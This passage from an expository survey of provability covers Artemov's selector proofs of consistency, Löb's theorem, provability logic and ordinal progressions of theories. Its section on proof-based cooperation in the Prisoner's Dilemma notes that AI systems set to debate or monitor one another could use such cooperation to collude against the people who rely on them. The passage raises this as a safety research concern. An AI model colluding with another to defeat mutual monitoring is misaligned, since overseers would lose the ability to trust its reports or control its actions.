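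4. PA proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, so it proves that 0 = 1 is not in D.

A program can carry out all these steps, and PA proves that the program always succeeds. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem because n depends on D. If a single formula of PA could serve as Trₙ for every derivation, PA would prove Con(PA).

In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov about a similar argument. It starts with PA, adds Con(PA), then adds the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on, and combines all the finite stages into one theory. Any derivation in the combined theory belongs to some stage, and the consistency of that stage is an axiom of the combined theory. So for each derivation, the combined theory proves that the derivation contains no contradiction. Artemov answered that this is a valid selector proof, although the combined theory cannot prove the single sentence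 that expresses its consistency.

### Does Con(PA) say too much?

Artemov objects to Con(PA) because it is false in some nonstandard models. The supposed proof of 0 = 1 in such a model is not a real derivation, so Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim Hilbert intended. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, replied that nonstandard models determine whether PA can prove a sentence, but not what the sentence means. Interpreted over the natural numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly if PA is consistent. The Paris–Harrington statement is also false in some nonstandard models, yet nobody concludes that its formal version is too strong.

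*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) strengthens Heck's comparison by showing that PA has selector proofs of both the Paris–Harrington statement and Goodstein's theorem. By Artemov's standard, PA would therefore prove both, even though they are famous for being unprovable in PA.

The quantifier in Con(PA) doesn't cause the difficulty either. PRA has no quantifiers, but it does not prove "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PRA". The standard refutation, as Artemov (2019) quotes it from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also uses a formula with a free variable and adds the quantifier only in the last step.

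Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, claims that PA proves that the consistency of PA is equivalent to the series. But the proof shows that Con(PA) is equivalent to the sentence "every sentence in the series is true". Both are single universal sentences, and PA proves neither. Neither one is the series itself, which adds nothing to PA.

Artemov also counts Hilbert's epsilon substitution as a selector method, and infers that Gödel's theorem never threatened it. But this method ends in numerical formulas, and PA can calculate whether those are true. If PA proved that the method always succeeds, it would also prove that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, which is Con(PA). Kripke's *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by another argument. If the method always succeeded, the system would be Σ1-sound as well as consistent,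 and a proof of this within the system leads to a contradiction.

### A selector for inconsistent theories

Another selector for the consistency series uses no truth predicates. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

- If it does not, write out the calculation that shows this as a proof in PA.
- If it does, extend that proof of 0 = 1 to a proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". This is possible because a contradiction implies everything.

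PA can prove that this function always produces a proof of the right sentence. Artemov described the construction in 2024, and Grobner shows that it works for any theory, consistent or not, that has an algorithm for its axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic. Heck had already pointed out that IΣ₁, the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ₁ formulas, can carry out the argument for PA + 0 = 1. The existence of a selector and a verifier is therefore no evidence that a theory is consistent.

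Gadsby shows that, for any property F that a calculation can check, PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2), … if and only if PA proves Con(PA) → ∀x F(x). For the consistency of PA, this condition is Con(PA) → Con(PA), which PA trivially proves.

Artemov answers that the second selector merely produces fake proofs. He also requires a *contentual* proof, an ordinary mathematical argument that D contains no contradiction, which the selector then formalises. The argument with partial truth predicates meets this requirement, but the trick with contradictions does not. He replies to the objection that this brings in an informal judgement in his 2026 survey, also called *Provability of Consistency*, where he argues that the standard view needs one too. Nothing in the formal syntax determines that Con(PA) expresses consistency better than Rosser's formula does.

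That is true, but the two judgements differ in how much they leave to the formal proof. Once people agree that Con(PA) means that PA is consistent, a proof of Con(PA) in any theory they trust gives them a reason to believe that PA is consistent. With selectors, the formal result is the same for the genuine method and the fake one, so all the support has to come from the informal argument, which relies on the axioms of PA, including induction for formulas of every complexity.

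The genuine selector also works for false theories. Artemov extends it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. One of these is PA + ¬Con(PA), which would prove its own consistency in Artemov's sense while also proving the sentence that expresses its inconsistency. He acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts the theory.

The partial truth predicates still give some mathematical results that the trick does not. Grobner describes a version that proves that the finite set of axioms used in D is consistent, which covers infinitely many other derivations too. This version also applies to set theory. In the 1980s Pudlák used similar methods to show that PA can prove "there is no contradiction of length at most m" in a number of steps polynomial in m, although there are exponentially many candidates to check.

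Paulo Guilherme Santos, Wilfried Sieg and Reinhard Kahle have proposed an alternative that they call *numeral consistency*. They prove that for every consistent theory T there is a correct Σ₁ description of the axioms of IΣ₁ with which IΣ₁ proves that, for every x, its own axioms imply that x does not code a contradiction in T. A simple example is the description "the usual axioms and, if T has a proof of 0 = 1, also 0 = 1". If x does not code a contradiction in T, a calculation shows this. If it does, 0 = 1 counts as an axiom and implies everything. As in Feferman's example, the description is correct only because T is consistent, so someone who doubts T's consistency has no reason to accept the description.

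### What the second theorem excludes

In 2019 Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov which consistency proofs the second theorem does prohibit. A lemma of Gadsby's gives an answer in terms of selectors. A selector proof is *compact* if all the proofs it selects use axioms from one finite part W of PA. For each such W, PA proves that every theorem of W is true. So if PA proves that W proves every sentence in the series, it can also prove that all those sentences hold, which for the consistency series is Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore excludes every compact selector proof of PA's consistency. Artemov's proof is not compact, because more complex derivations need truth predicates and induction axioms of higher complexity.

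Gadsby also measures the difference with the ω-rule, which infers ∀x F(x) from all the instances of F(x). The theorems of PA are the sentences that have PA-verifiable derivations of height below ε₀ using this rule. A formula has a selector proof exactly when its generalisation has a verifiable derivation of height at most ε₀. Using one selector to verify another does not make any more formulas provable.

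Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof, even a non-compact one, of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). By Gadsby's criterion, such a proof would require PA to prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency in the usual sense, which the second theorem rules out.

PA does have selector proofs for some extensions of itself. One such extension adds *slow consistency*, the statement that for every n at which the fast-growing function F_ε₀ has a value, the fragment of PA with induction for Σn formulas is consistent. PA does not prove slow consistency, but slow consistency is weaker than Con(PA), since PA cannot prove that F_ε₀ has a value for every n.

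Hilbert wanted to justify strong theories by weaker means, and Gadsby's lemma counts against Artemov's approach for that purpose. IΣ₁ is finitely axiomatizable and proves everything that PRA proves. If PA could verify that some selector gives, for each derivation in PA, a PRA proof that the derivation contains no contradiction, the selector proof would be compact and PA would prove Con(PA). So even on Artemov's notion of proof, finitary reasoning in Tait's sense cannot prove that PA is consistent. A weak theory can verify that Artemov's selector works, but the selected proofs use the full strength of PA.

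The proof theorist Anton Freund had objected along these lines in the *Provability of Consistency* debate, noting that finitary reasoning usually means PRA and that the obstacle for theories weaker than PA does not depend on how one interprets Con(PA). PA proves Con(PRA) but PRA does not, however one interprets that sentence.

Freund added that selector proofs do not deliver the main benefit Hilbert expected from a consistency proof, the guarantee that ideal methods prove no false Π1 sentence. Suppose PA proved Fermat's theorem and someone then found a counterexample. Writing out the calculation would give a derivation D of 0 = 1 in PA. Artemov's selector would still produce a proof in PA that D does not contain 0 = 1, but D would already have shown that PA proves everything.

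## What does Löb's theorem say about trusting one's own proofs?

Gödel's sentence G is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case. The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence H such that

T proves H ↔ □H.

It seems possible that T proves H, and also possible that it does not. If T proves H, then □H is true, and so is H. If T does not prove H, then both are false. The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", can likewise be taken as either true or false, and Kripke's construction does not determine which.

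Kreisel pointed out in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses for provability. Take the formula "x is provable and x is not 0 = 1". T proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy it. So T proves that 0 = 1 is equivalent to its own "provability" in this sense, and T refutes 0 = 1. Löb settled the question in 1955 for the standard formula □, which satisfies the derivability conditions D1 to D3. T does prove H, because of a more general result:

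*Löb's theorem.* If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

H meets the assumption, since □H → H is half of the equivalence that defines it.

### The Santa Claus argument

The proof resembles a paradox that the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists". The table shows an argument that Santa Claus exists beside the proof of Löb's theorem. The diagonal lemma supplies the proof's counterpart to S, a sentence L that is equivalent in T to □L → φ.

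| Line | Santa Claus | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S amounts to "if S is true, Santa exists" | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | if S is true, then "if S is true, Santa exists" is true | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 1, D1 and D2 |
| 3 | if S is true, then if "S is true" is true, "Santa exists" is true | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | if S is true, "S is true" is true | □L → □□L | D3 |
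| 5 | if S is true, "Santa exists" is true | □L → □φ | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | if S is true, Santa exists | □L → φ | line 5 and □φ → φ |
| 7 | S | L | lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | S is true | □L | line 7 and D1 |
| 9 | Santa exists | φ | lines 6 and 8 |

The two arguments differ in their justification for line 6. In English, the step from "'Santa exists' is true" to "Santa exists" seems to need no justification, and it works for any sentence, so the argument would prove anything. Tarski's theorem blocks this argument in arithmetic, because no arithmetic formula behaves like "true" for every sentence. With provability, the step is the assumption of Löb's theorem, and it holds only for some φ.

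The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. Since T proves 0 ≠ 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove 0 = 1.

One can also derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose that T does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent.
2. By the second theorem, T + ¬φ does not prove Con(T + ¬φ).
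3. A contradiction follows from T + ¬φ exactly if T proves φ, and T can prove this fact. Con(T + ¬φ) therefore amounts to ¬□φ.
4. So T does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, which is □φ → φ reversed.

### Which reflection principles can a theory prove?

Logicians call the sentences □φ → φ *reflection principles*. Together they state that whatever T proves is true, which people assume when they rely on T. If T proves φ, it trivially proves □φ → φ, but the principle is then unnecessary because φ is already proved. By Löb's theorem, T proves no other reflection principles, so it fails to prove the principle for every sentence it can't prove, not just for a few odd self-referential ones.

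Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. PA can prove "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" only if it proves the hypothesis itself, even though the conditional seems obvious whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, a proof of the conditional in PA would mean that PA is unsound.

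The reason lies in nonstandard models. If T does not prove φ, then by the argument above T is consistent with □φ and ¬φ together. In a model of T where both hold, the supposed proof of φ is a nonstandard element.

This difficulty disappears once a particular proof is on display. For each number n, T proves

Proof(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

For each number n, T proves Proof(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ. If n codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ and hence the implication. If it does not, T refutes Proof(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation, and the implication follows. This *explicit reflection* covers every number separately, but the general statement, ∀x (Proof(x, ⌜φ⌝) → φ), is equivalent to □φ → φ. T can even prove that it proves all the instances, because the two cases amount to a selector in Artemov's sense. In the 1990s Artemov developed a *logic of proofs* that names individual proofs and has explicit reflection as an axiom.

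T may also satisfy a weaker form of trust, which is a rule instead of an implication. If T is Σ1-sound and proves □φ, then a proof of φ really exists, so T proves φ. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, call this rule Kreisel's condition. It lets one infer φ from a finished proof of □φ, but not from the assumption that φ is provable. If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) lacks even this rule, because it proves its own inconsistency.

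Mathematicians who believe whatever PA proves therefore accept more than PA proves. They can add the reflection principles for PA as axioms, but the larger theory cannot prove its own reflection principles either. People who check each proof themselves can ignore this limit, but it matters when one has to decide in advance whether to rely on proofs that nobody has seen yet, as a software agent must when it considers building a successor.

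### The logic of provability

*Provability logic* studies the general laws that □ obeys, whatever sentences one applies it to. Its standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. The formulas of GL consist of letters, the usual connectives, □, and ⊥ for a contradiction. Besides the propositional tautologies, it has the axioms

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

and two rules, modus ponens and *necessitation*, which infers □A from a theorem A. The counterpart of D3, □A → □□A, follows from these. The second axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside the theory, and T can prove it for every sentence.

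A short calculation with ⊥ in place of A shows how the system works:

1. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, by Löb's axiom.
2. □¬□⊥ → □⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is the same as ¬□⊥.
3. ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, by reversing line 2.

In arithmetic, line 3 becomes Con(T) → ¬□Con(T). T therefore proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that, if T is Σ1-sound, GL proves every modal formula whose translations into arithmetic are all provable in T. A translation replaces the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reads □ as provability in T. Conversely, T proves every translation of a formula that GL proves.

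GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite diagram of a certain kind. The worlds are points joined by arrows. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting world, and if a chain of arrows connects one world to another, a direct arrow does too. Each letter is true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, is true at every world. If □A is false at a world w, then A is false at some world that w has an arrow to. Since the diagram is finite and has no loops, we can choose such a world v so that none of its own arrows lead to a world where A is false. Then □A is true at v and A is false there, so □A → A is false at v and □(□A → A) is false at w. Reflection, □p → p, can be false at a world with no outgoing arrows, because □p is true there automatically but p may be false.

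For each formula, it is enough to examine diagrams up to a certain size. An algorithm can therefore decide which general laws of provability hold, although no algorithm can decide which sentences T proves.

If T is sound, the reflection principles are still true. Solovay showed that we get all the modal formulas whose translations are true if we add □A → A to the theorems of GL for every A and then stop using necessitation. If we kept using it, we could derive □¬□⊥, which is false, from ¬□⊥, which is true. S4, the modal logic Gödel used to describe provability in 1933, has both reflection and necessitation, so it cannot describe provability in a formal system.

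Saitou and Noguchi proved both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and Solovay's theorem in Lean. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem, or of the incompleteness theorems carried out entirely within arithmetic.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also gives a way to prove sentences. If T proves that a sentence is true if T proves it, then T proves the sentence. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies this to programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The project began at a MIRI workshop in 2013.

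In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so classical game theory predicts that both will defect. Now suppose the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before choosing.

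A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can then cooperate safely, but it defects if the other program's code differs by even a comment. *FairBot* instead cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

It is not obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

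1. From the programs' code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove the result. It does not require the two programs to share a programming language or even a formal system.

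By Löb's theorem, the programs reach whichever outcome they try to prove. A program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent defects will defect against its own copy, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped.

If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does. But PA cannot prove this in general. Let φ be the sentence "X cooperates with FairBot", and let □φ mean that PA proves φ. The claim that X does not exploit FairBot is then □φ → φ, an instance of reflection, which by Löb's theorem PA proves only if it proves φ. For an opponent that always defects, the claim is equivalent to Con(PA). FairBot's cooperation also depends on Löb's theorem, but its designers have to trust that PA is sound without a proof in PA.

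The same limit affects a more selective program. FairBot cooperates even with programs that always cooperate, although it could defect against them without penalty. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot searches for this proof in PA + Con(PA).

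### Proofs of limited length

A program that searches through all proofs may never finish. Critch, then at MIRI, considered a FairBot that stops after checking all proofs of up to k characters. The notation □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, in the form needed here, applies to a statement p(k) about the number k. If T proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

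The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths:

1. Choose a budget g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that T proves equivalent to □ψ(k) → p(k), with □ limited to proofs of at most g(k) characters.
2. Löb's steps show that T proves ψ(k) for all large k. Each step makes the proofs in question longer, but they stay below k characters.
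3. This is a single proof of fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, one only has to write down k, which takes about log k digits. So ψ(k) has a proof within the budget g(k).
4. The if-clause of ψ(k) is therefore true, and p(k) follows.

If p(k) is the statement that two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate, the assumption holds by the design of the program, so they cooperate once k is large enough. The apparent regress does not exhaust the search because, by Step 3, one short proof covers all large k at once.

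Step 2 depends on how much longer a proof becomes when T has to verify it formally. Critch expected the length to grow only in proportion to the original proof, and later versions of the theorem assumed this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead proves, for PA with two extra symbols for the actions, that the length grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument verifies only proofs whose length is about a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is eventually far smaller than k.

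They did the work in Lean, using Saitou and Noguchi's library. The code is about 159,000 lines long, with 96,000 of them for the polynomial bound. AI agents wrote most of it, but this does not affect how much we can trust the result, because Lean checks every step.

The checked proofs corrected a published claim about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The claim was that this program cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Suppose there is a short proof that the program defects. The same proof shows that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true, because its if-clause is false. The program then finds a proof of that sentence and defects. Since a short proof of its defection would make it defect, the bounded theorem implies that it defects against everyone when k is large.

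Duclaux and colleagues also showed that the bounded FairBot defects against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Exchanging the two action symbols turns every proof in their system into another of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must defect while its mirror image cooperates.

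They are interested in such programs partly because AI systems could collude. Some proposals for AI safety have AI systems debate or monitor one another. If each system has an incentive to report the other, but both would do better by staying silent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, likewise warns that programs able to read each other could collude in ways that people can neither match nor detect. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents. At one setting, mutual defection was the only stable outcome when programs had 47 per cent of the information needed to identify an opponent, but at 48 per cent every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. A jump this sharp may be peculiar to a small set of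 hand-written programs, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

### How long must the proofs be?

Neither Critch's theorem nor the Lean proofs give how large k has to be before two bounded FairBots cooperate. The polynomial bound alone guarantees nothing at practical lengths, because the 16th power of log₂ k is larger than k for every k from 3 to about 3 × 10³². Cooperation may well begin at much smaller k. Levine poses a more general open problem, which is how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show what proof length is enough for Löbian cooperation.

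A related problem arises when a proof search fails. Suppose a program defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent is one particular program. Against FairBot, which is a different program, its search fails and it cooperates. For FairBot to cooperate too, it must prove, within k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing. Of the 78 pairings that Duclaux and colleagues analysed, 9 depend on facts of this kind. A short enough proof in any of these 9 would show that the system can prove, in about n characters, that no proof of up to about n characters leads to a contradiction, and nobody knows whether it can.

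By Pudlák's result, such proofs need only polynomial length, but they cannot be arbitrarily short. According to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026), Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof that T has no contradiction of up to n characters needs at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε > 0. This lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved that it has no contradiction of any length, writing a particular n into that proof would add only about log n characters and prove the statement for that n. For large n, this proof would be shorter than the bound allows.

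## What is gained by adding trust in a theory to the theory, over and over?

People who rely on PA presumably believe Con(PA) and can add it as an axiom. They can then add the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on:

- PA(0) = PA
- PA(1) = PA(0) + Con(PA(0))
- PA(2) = PA(1) + Con(PA(1))

PA(ω), the theory Vardi asked Artemov about, combines all the finite stages. Adding its consistency statement gives PA(ω + 1) = PA(ω) + Con(PA(ω)), and the process continues from there. If PA is sound, all the finite stages are sound too, and each proves something the one before does not. In 1939 Turing asked how much incompleteness one could remove by continuing through the infinite ordinals.

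### The choice at ω

So far, "Con(PA(ω))" does not name a definite sentence. A consistency statement contains a formula that describes the axioms, and two correct descriptions can give very different statements, as Feferman's axioms\* showed. A finite stage adds only finitely many sentences to PA, so its description can list them. PA(ω) adds infinitely many, so its description needs a program that generates them. The usual definition therefore does not even determine PA(ω + 1), as Walsh (2021) notes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*.

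One has to fix a *notation*, a computable way of representing the ordinals. In Kleene's system, the notation for a limit ordinal is essentially a program that lists notations for smaller ordinals approaching it. The diagonal lemma then gives a single formula that defines the axioms of every stage as those of PA plus the consistency statements of all earlier stages.

### Turing's completeness theorem

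Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence φ, there is a notation for ω + 1 under which PA(ω + 1) proves φ. Let φ be ∀x A(x), where a calculation can check each A(n). Let e be a program that, given n, checks A(0), …, A(n). If all are true, e outputs the notation for n. If any is false, e outputs the notation for e + 1, the stage directly after the one e denotes. The program e can refer to its own code by the same method that proves the diagonal lemma.

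1. Since φ is true, e lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is a notation for ω.
2. If φ were false, e would list e + 1. Stage e would then contain the axioms of stage e + 1, one of which is that stage e is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, stage e would be inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out step 2, so it proves that if φ is false, stage e is inconsistent.
4. Stage e + 1 has the consistency of stage e as an axiom, so it proves φ.

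The proof depends on choosing e so that checking that e is a notation for ω requires checking that A(n) holds for every n, which is φ itself. If φ were false, stage e + 1 would still prove it, but only because that stage would be inconsistent. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", and gave the example of Fermat's last theorem, which one would have to assume true in order to accept the notation.

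No single notation works for all true Π1 sentences. If one did, the resulting stage would be a consistent formal system that proved all of them, and searching through its proofs would solve the halting problem.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing also considered adding every sentence of the form □φ → φ at each stage, a principle logicians now call *local reflection*. He conjectured that this would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962. If a sound stage T proves φ, then □φ → φ follows from φ. If T does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, and □φ → φ follows from that. By induction, every sound stage follows from PA together with all true Π1 sentences. These do not prove every true sentence of arithmetic, because a formula of arithmetic can define the set of their consequences, while by Tarski's theorem no formula of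 arithmetic can define the set of true sentences.

Feferman obtained completeness by using *uniform reflection* instead, which consists of the sentences

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □φ(x) means that T proves φ for the numeral of x. It allows one to pass from "T proves every instance" to the general statement. With this step, every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage under some notation.

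Feferman's own proof is notoriously intricate. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a much shorter one:

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, there is a tree of finite attempts to build a complete counterexample to φ, and φ is true exactly if no attempt can continue forever. Arranging the attempts in a suitable linear order L makes φ equivalent, provably in ACA₀, to the claim that L is a well-ordering.
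2. ACA₀ with this claim proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with induction along L. PA with induction along L therefore proves φ.
3. Iterating uniform reflection along L, with one extra stage at the top, proves induction along L.

For step 3, suppose that the theory at point b proves induction up to each c below b. Uniform reflection combines these infinitely many proofs into one statement about all c below b, and induction up to b follows. Justifying this at every point seems to require induction along L, which would be circular. Löb's theorem avoids this circularity because it implies that a claim holds at every point if one can prove that it holds at b whenever it is *provable* that it holds at all points below b. Proof theorists call this *reflexive induction*.

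None of the three steps uses the truth of φ, so the same construction also gives a stage that proves φ when φ is false. In that case L is not a well-ordering and the stage is unsound. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether φ is true, so the theorem, like Turing's, is not a method for discovering truths. Feferman also found single paths through the notations along which uniform reflection proves all arithmetical truths. But according to Walsh, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of truths.

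Pakhomov and colleagues also determined how long the iterations must be. If the iterations can follow any computable ordering that PA proves to be linear, a well-ordering of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence, and some true Π₂ₙ sentence needs more than ωⁿ. Every true arithmetical sentence can therefore be proved by an iteration shorter than ω^ω, which is far smaller than ε₀. Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result, because it means that the length of the shortest iteration that proves a sentence is not a good measure of the sentence's strength.

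### Theories that descend forever

In Turing's progressions each theory proves the consistency of the ones before it. One can also ask for an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves the consistency of the *next*. A finite circle is impossible, because T₀ could then chain the proofs together and prove its own consistency. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of this kind, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found the answer:

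- There is a computable sequence of sound extensions of PA in which each theory proves the consistency of the next.
- There is no computably enumerable sequence of consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

Here and below, each theory must have axioms that a program can list. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) adapts a construction by Albert Visser that also yields a sequence of the first kind. Let Tₙ be PA + Con(Tₙ₊₁) if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and PA otherwise. Each theory refers to the next, but the diagonal lemma makes the definition legitimate.

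1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent and that n is the smallest code of a contradiction. Then Tₙ is PA, Tₙ₋₁ is PA + Con(PA), and T₀ is what one gets after n such steps. ZF proves that every theory obtained in this way is consistent.
2. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.
3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is consistent too.
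4. A consistent extension of PA proves no false Π1 sentence. Con(T₁) is therefore true, so Con(T₂) is true as well, and so on. All the theories are sound.

The descent continues only because ZF is consistent, which PA does not prove.

In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) showed that computable descending sequences of theories are impossible under a stronger requirement. A theory is *n-consistent* if it is consistent with every true Πₙ sentence, so 1-consistency is the same as Σ₁-soundness. They proved that there is no computably enumerable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. The result holds for theories that extend BΣ₁, a weak arithmetic with the collection principle for Σ₁ formulas.

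1. Assume D. The statement that each theory from T₁ onwards proves the 2-consistency of its successor is a true Π2 sentence, since it says that for every n a certain proof exists.
2. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this sentence.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together with the sentence from step 1 this implies D, with T₁ as the new starting point. So BΣ₁ + D is consistent.
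4. BΣ₁ + D has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

Step 2 fails with plain consistency, because a consistent theory can refute a true Π2 sentence. In the second result of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, the assumption about PA avoids this problem, because every theory in the sequence contains PA and so proves the sentence itself.

| What each theory proves about the next | Condition on the theories | Can a program list such a sequence? |
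|---|---|---|
| consistency | sound | yes |
| consistency | consistent, and PA proves that the sequence descends | no |
| 1-consistency | 1-consistent | yes |
| 2-consistency | 2-consistent | no |
| every instance of uniform reflection | consistent | yes |

The last row is Visser's original sequence, which uses uniform reflection where the construction above uses Con(Tₙ₊₁). Uniform reflection implies 2-consistency, so the theories cannot all be 2-consistent, and they are not even 1-consistent. T₀ can reproduce the argument against D, which shows that the descent must stop somewhere. By the definition of the sequence, it stops only if ZF is inconsistent, so T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. So an unsound theory can prove much stronger claims about its successor than a sound one could, without contradiction.

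Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether a program with access to a solution to the halting problem could list a descending sequence of 2-consistent theories. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the theories are specified. For some such sequences, the program can decide which sentences are axioms of which theory. But if each theory has to use the definition of the sequence to identify the next, then there is no such sequence for which the program can output, for each n, the code of a program for the nth theory, Tₙ.

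### Reflection as a measure of strength

All known descending sequences use self-reference or similar tricks. Theories that mathematicians arrived at for other reasons, from weak arithmetics to strong set theories, seem to be linearly ordered by consistency strength, with no infinite descending sequences. Nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" theory, so nobody knows how to state this observation as a theorem.

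Pakhomov and Walsh gave a partial explanation by replacing consistency with Π¹₁-soundness, the truth of all provable Π¹₁ sentences (those with one "for all sets" in front of an arithmetical formula). There is no infinite sequence, computable or not, of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀ in which each theory proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next. Each of these theories therefore has an ordinal rank, which can be defined without choosing an ordinal notation. For theories somewhat stronger than ACA₀, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal from ordinal analysis.

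Turing hoped to classify theorems of arithmetic by "depth", meaning the ordinal at which they become provable. His completeness theorem rules this out if any ordinal notation is allowed, but Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev made it work by fixing a natural notation in advance. Beklemishev starts from EA⁺, a weak arithmetic in which one can iterate exponentiation, and adds consistency statements stage by stage. The *Π1 ordinal* of a theory is the limit of the stages that the theory contains. For PA it is ε₀, and for PA + Con(PA) it is ε₀·2. The usual proof-theoretic ordinal is the same for both theories, because adding a true Π1 sentence does not change it.

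Schmerl's conservation theorems make such calculations possible. They show that adding uniform reflection for Πₙ₊₁ formulas α times gives the same Πₙ theorems as adding it for Πₙ formulas ω^α times. PA is equivalent to a weak arithmetic plus uniform reflection for formulas of every complexity. Reducing reflection for more complex formulas to repeated consistency statements takes taller towers of ω's, and the limit of these towers is ε₀.

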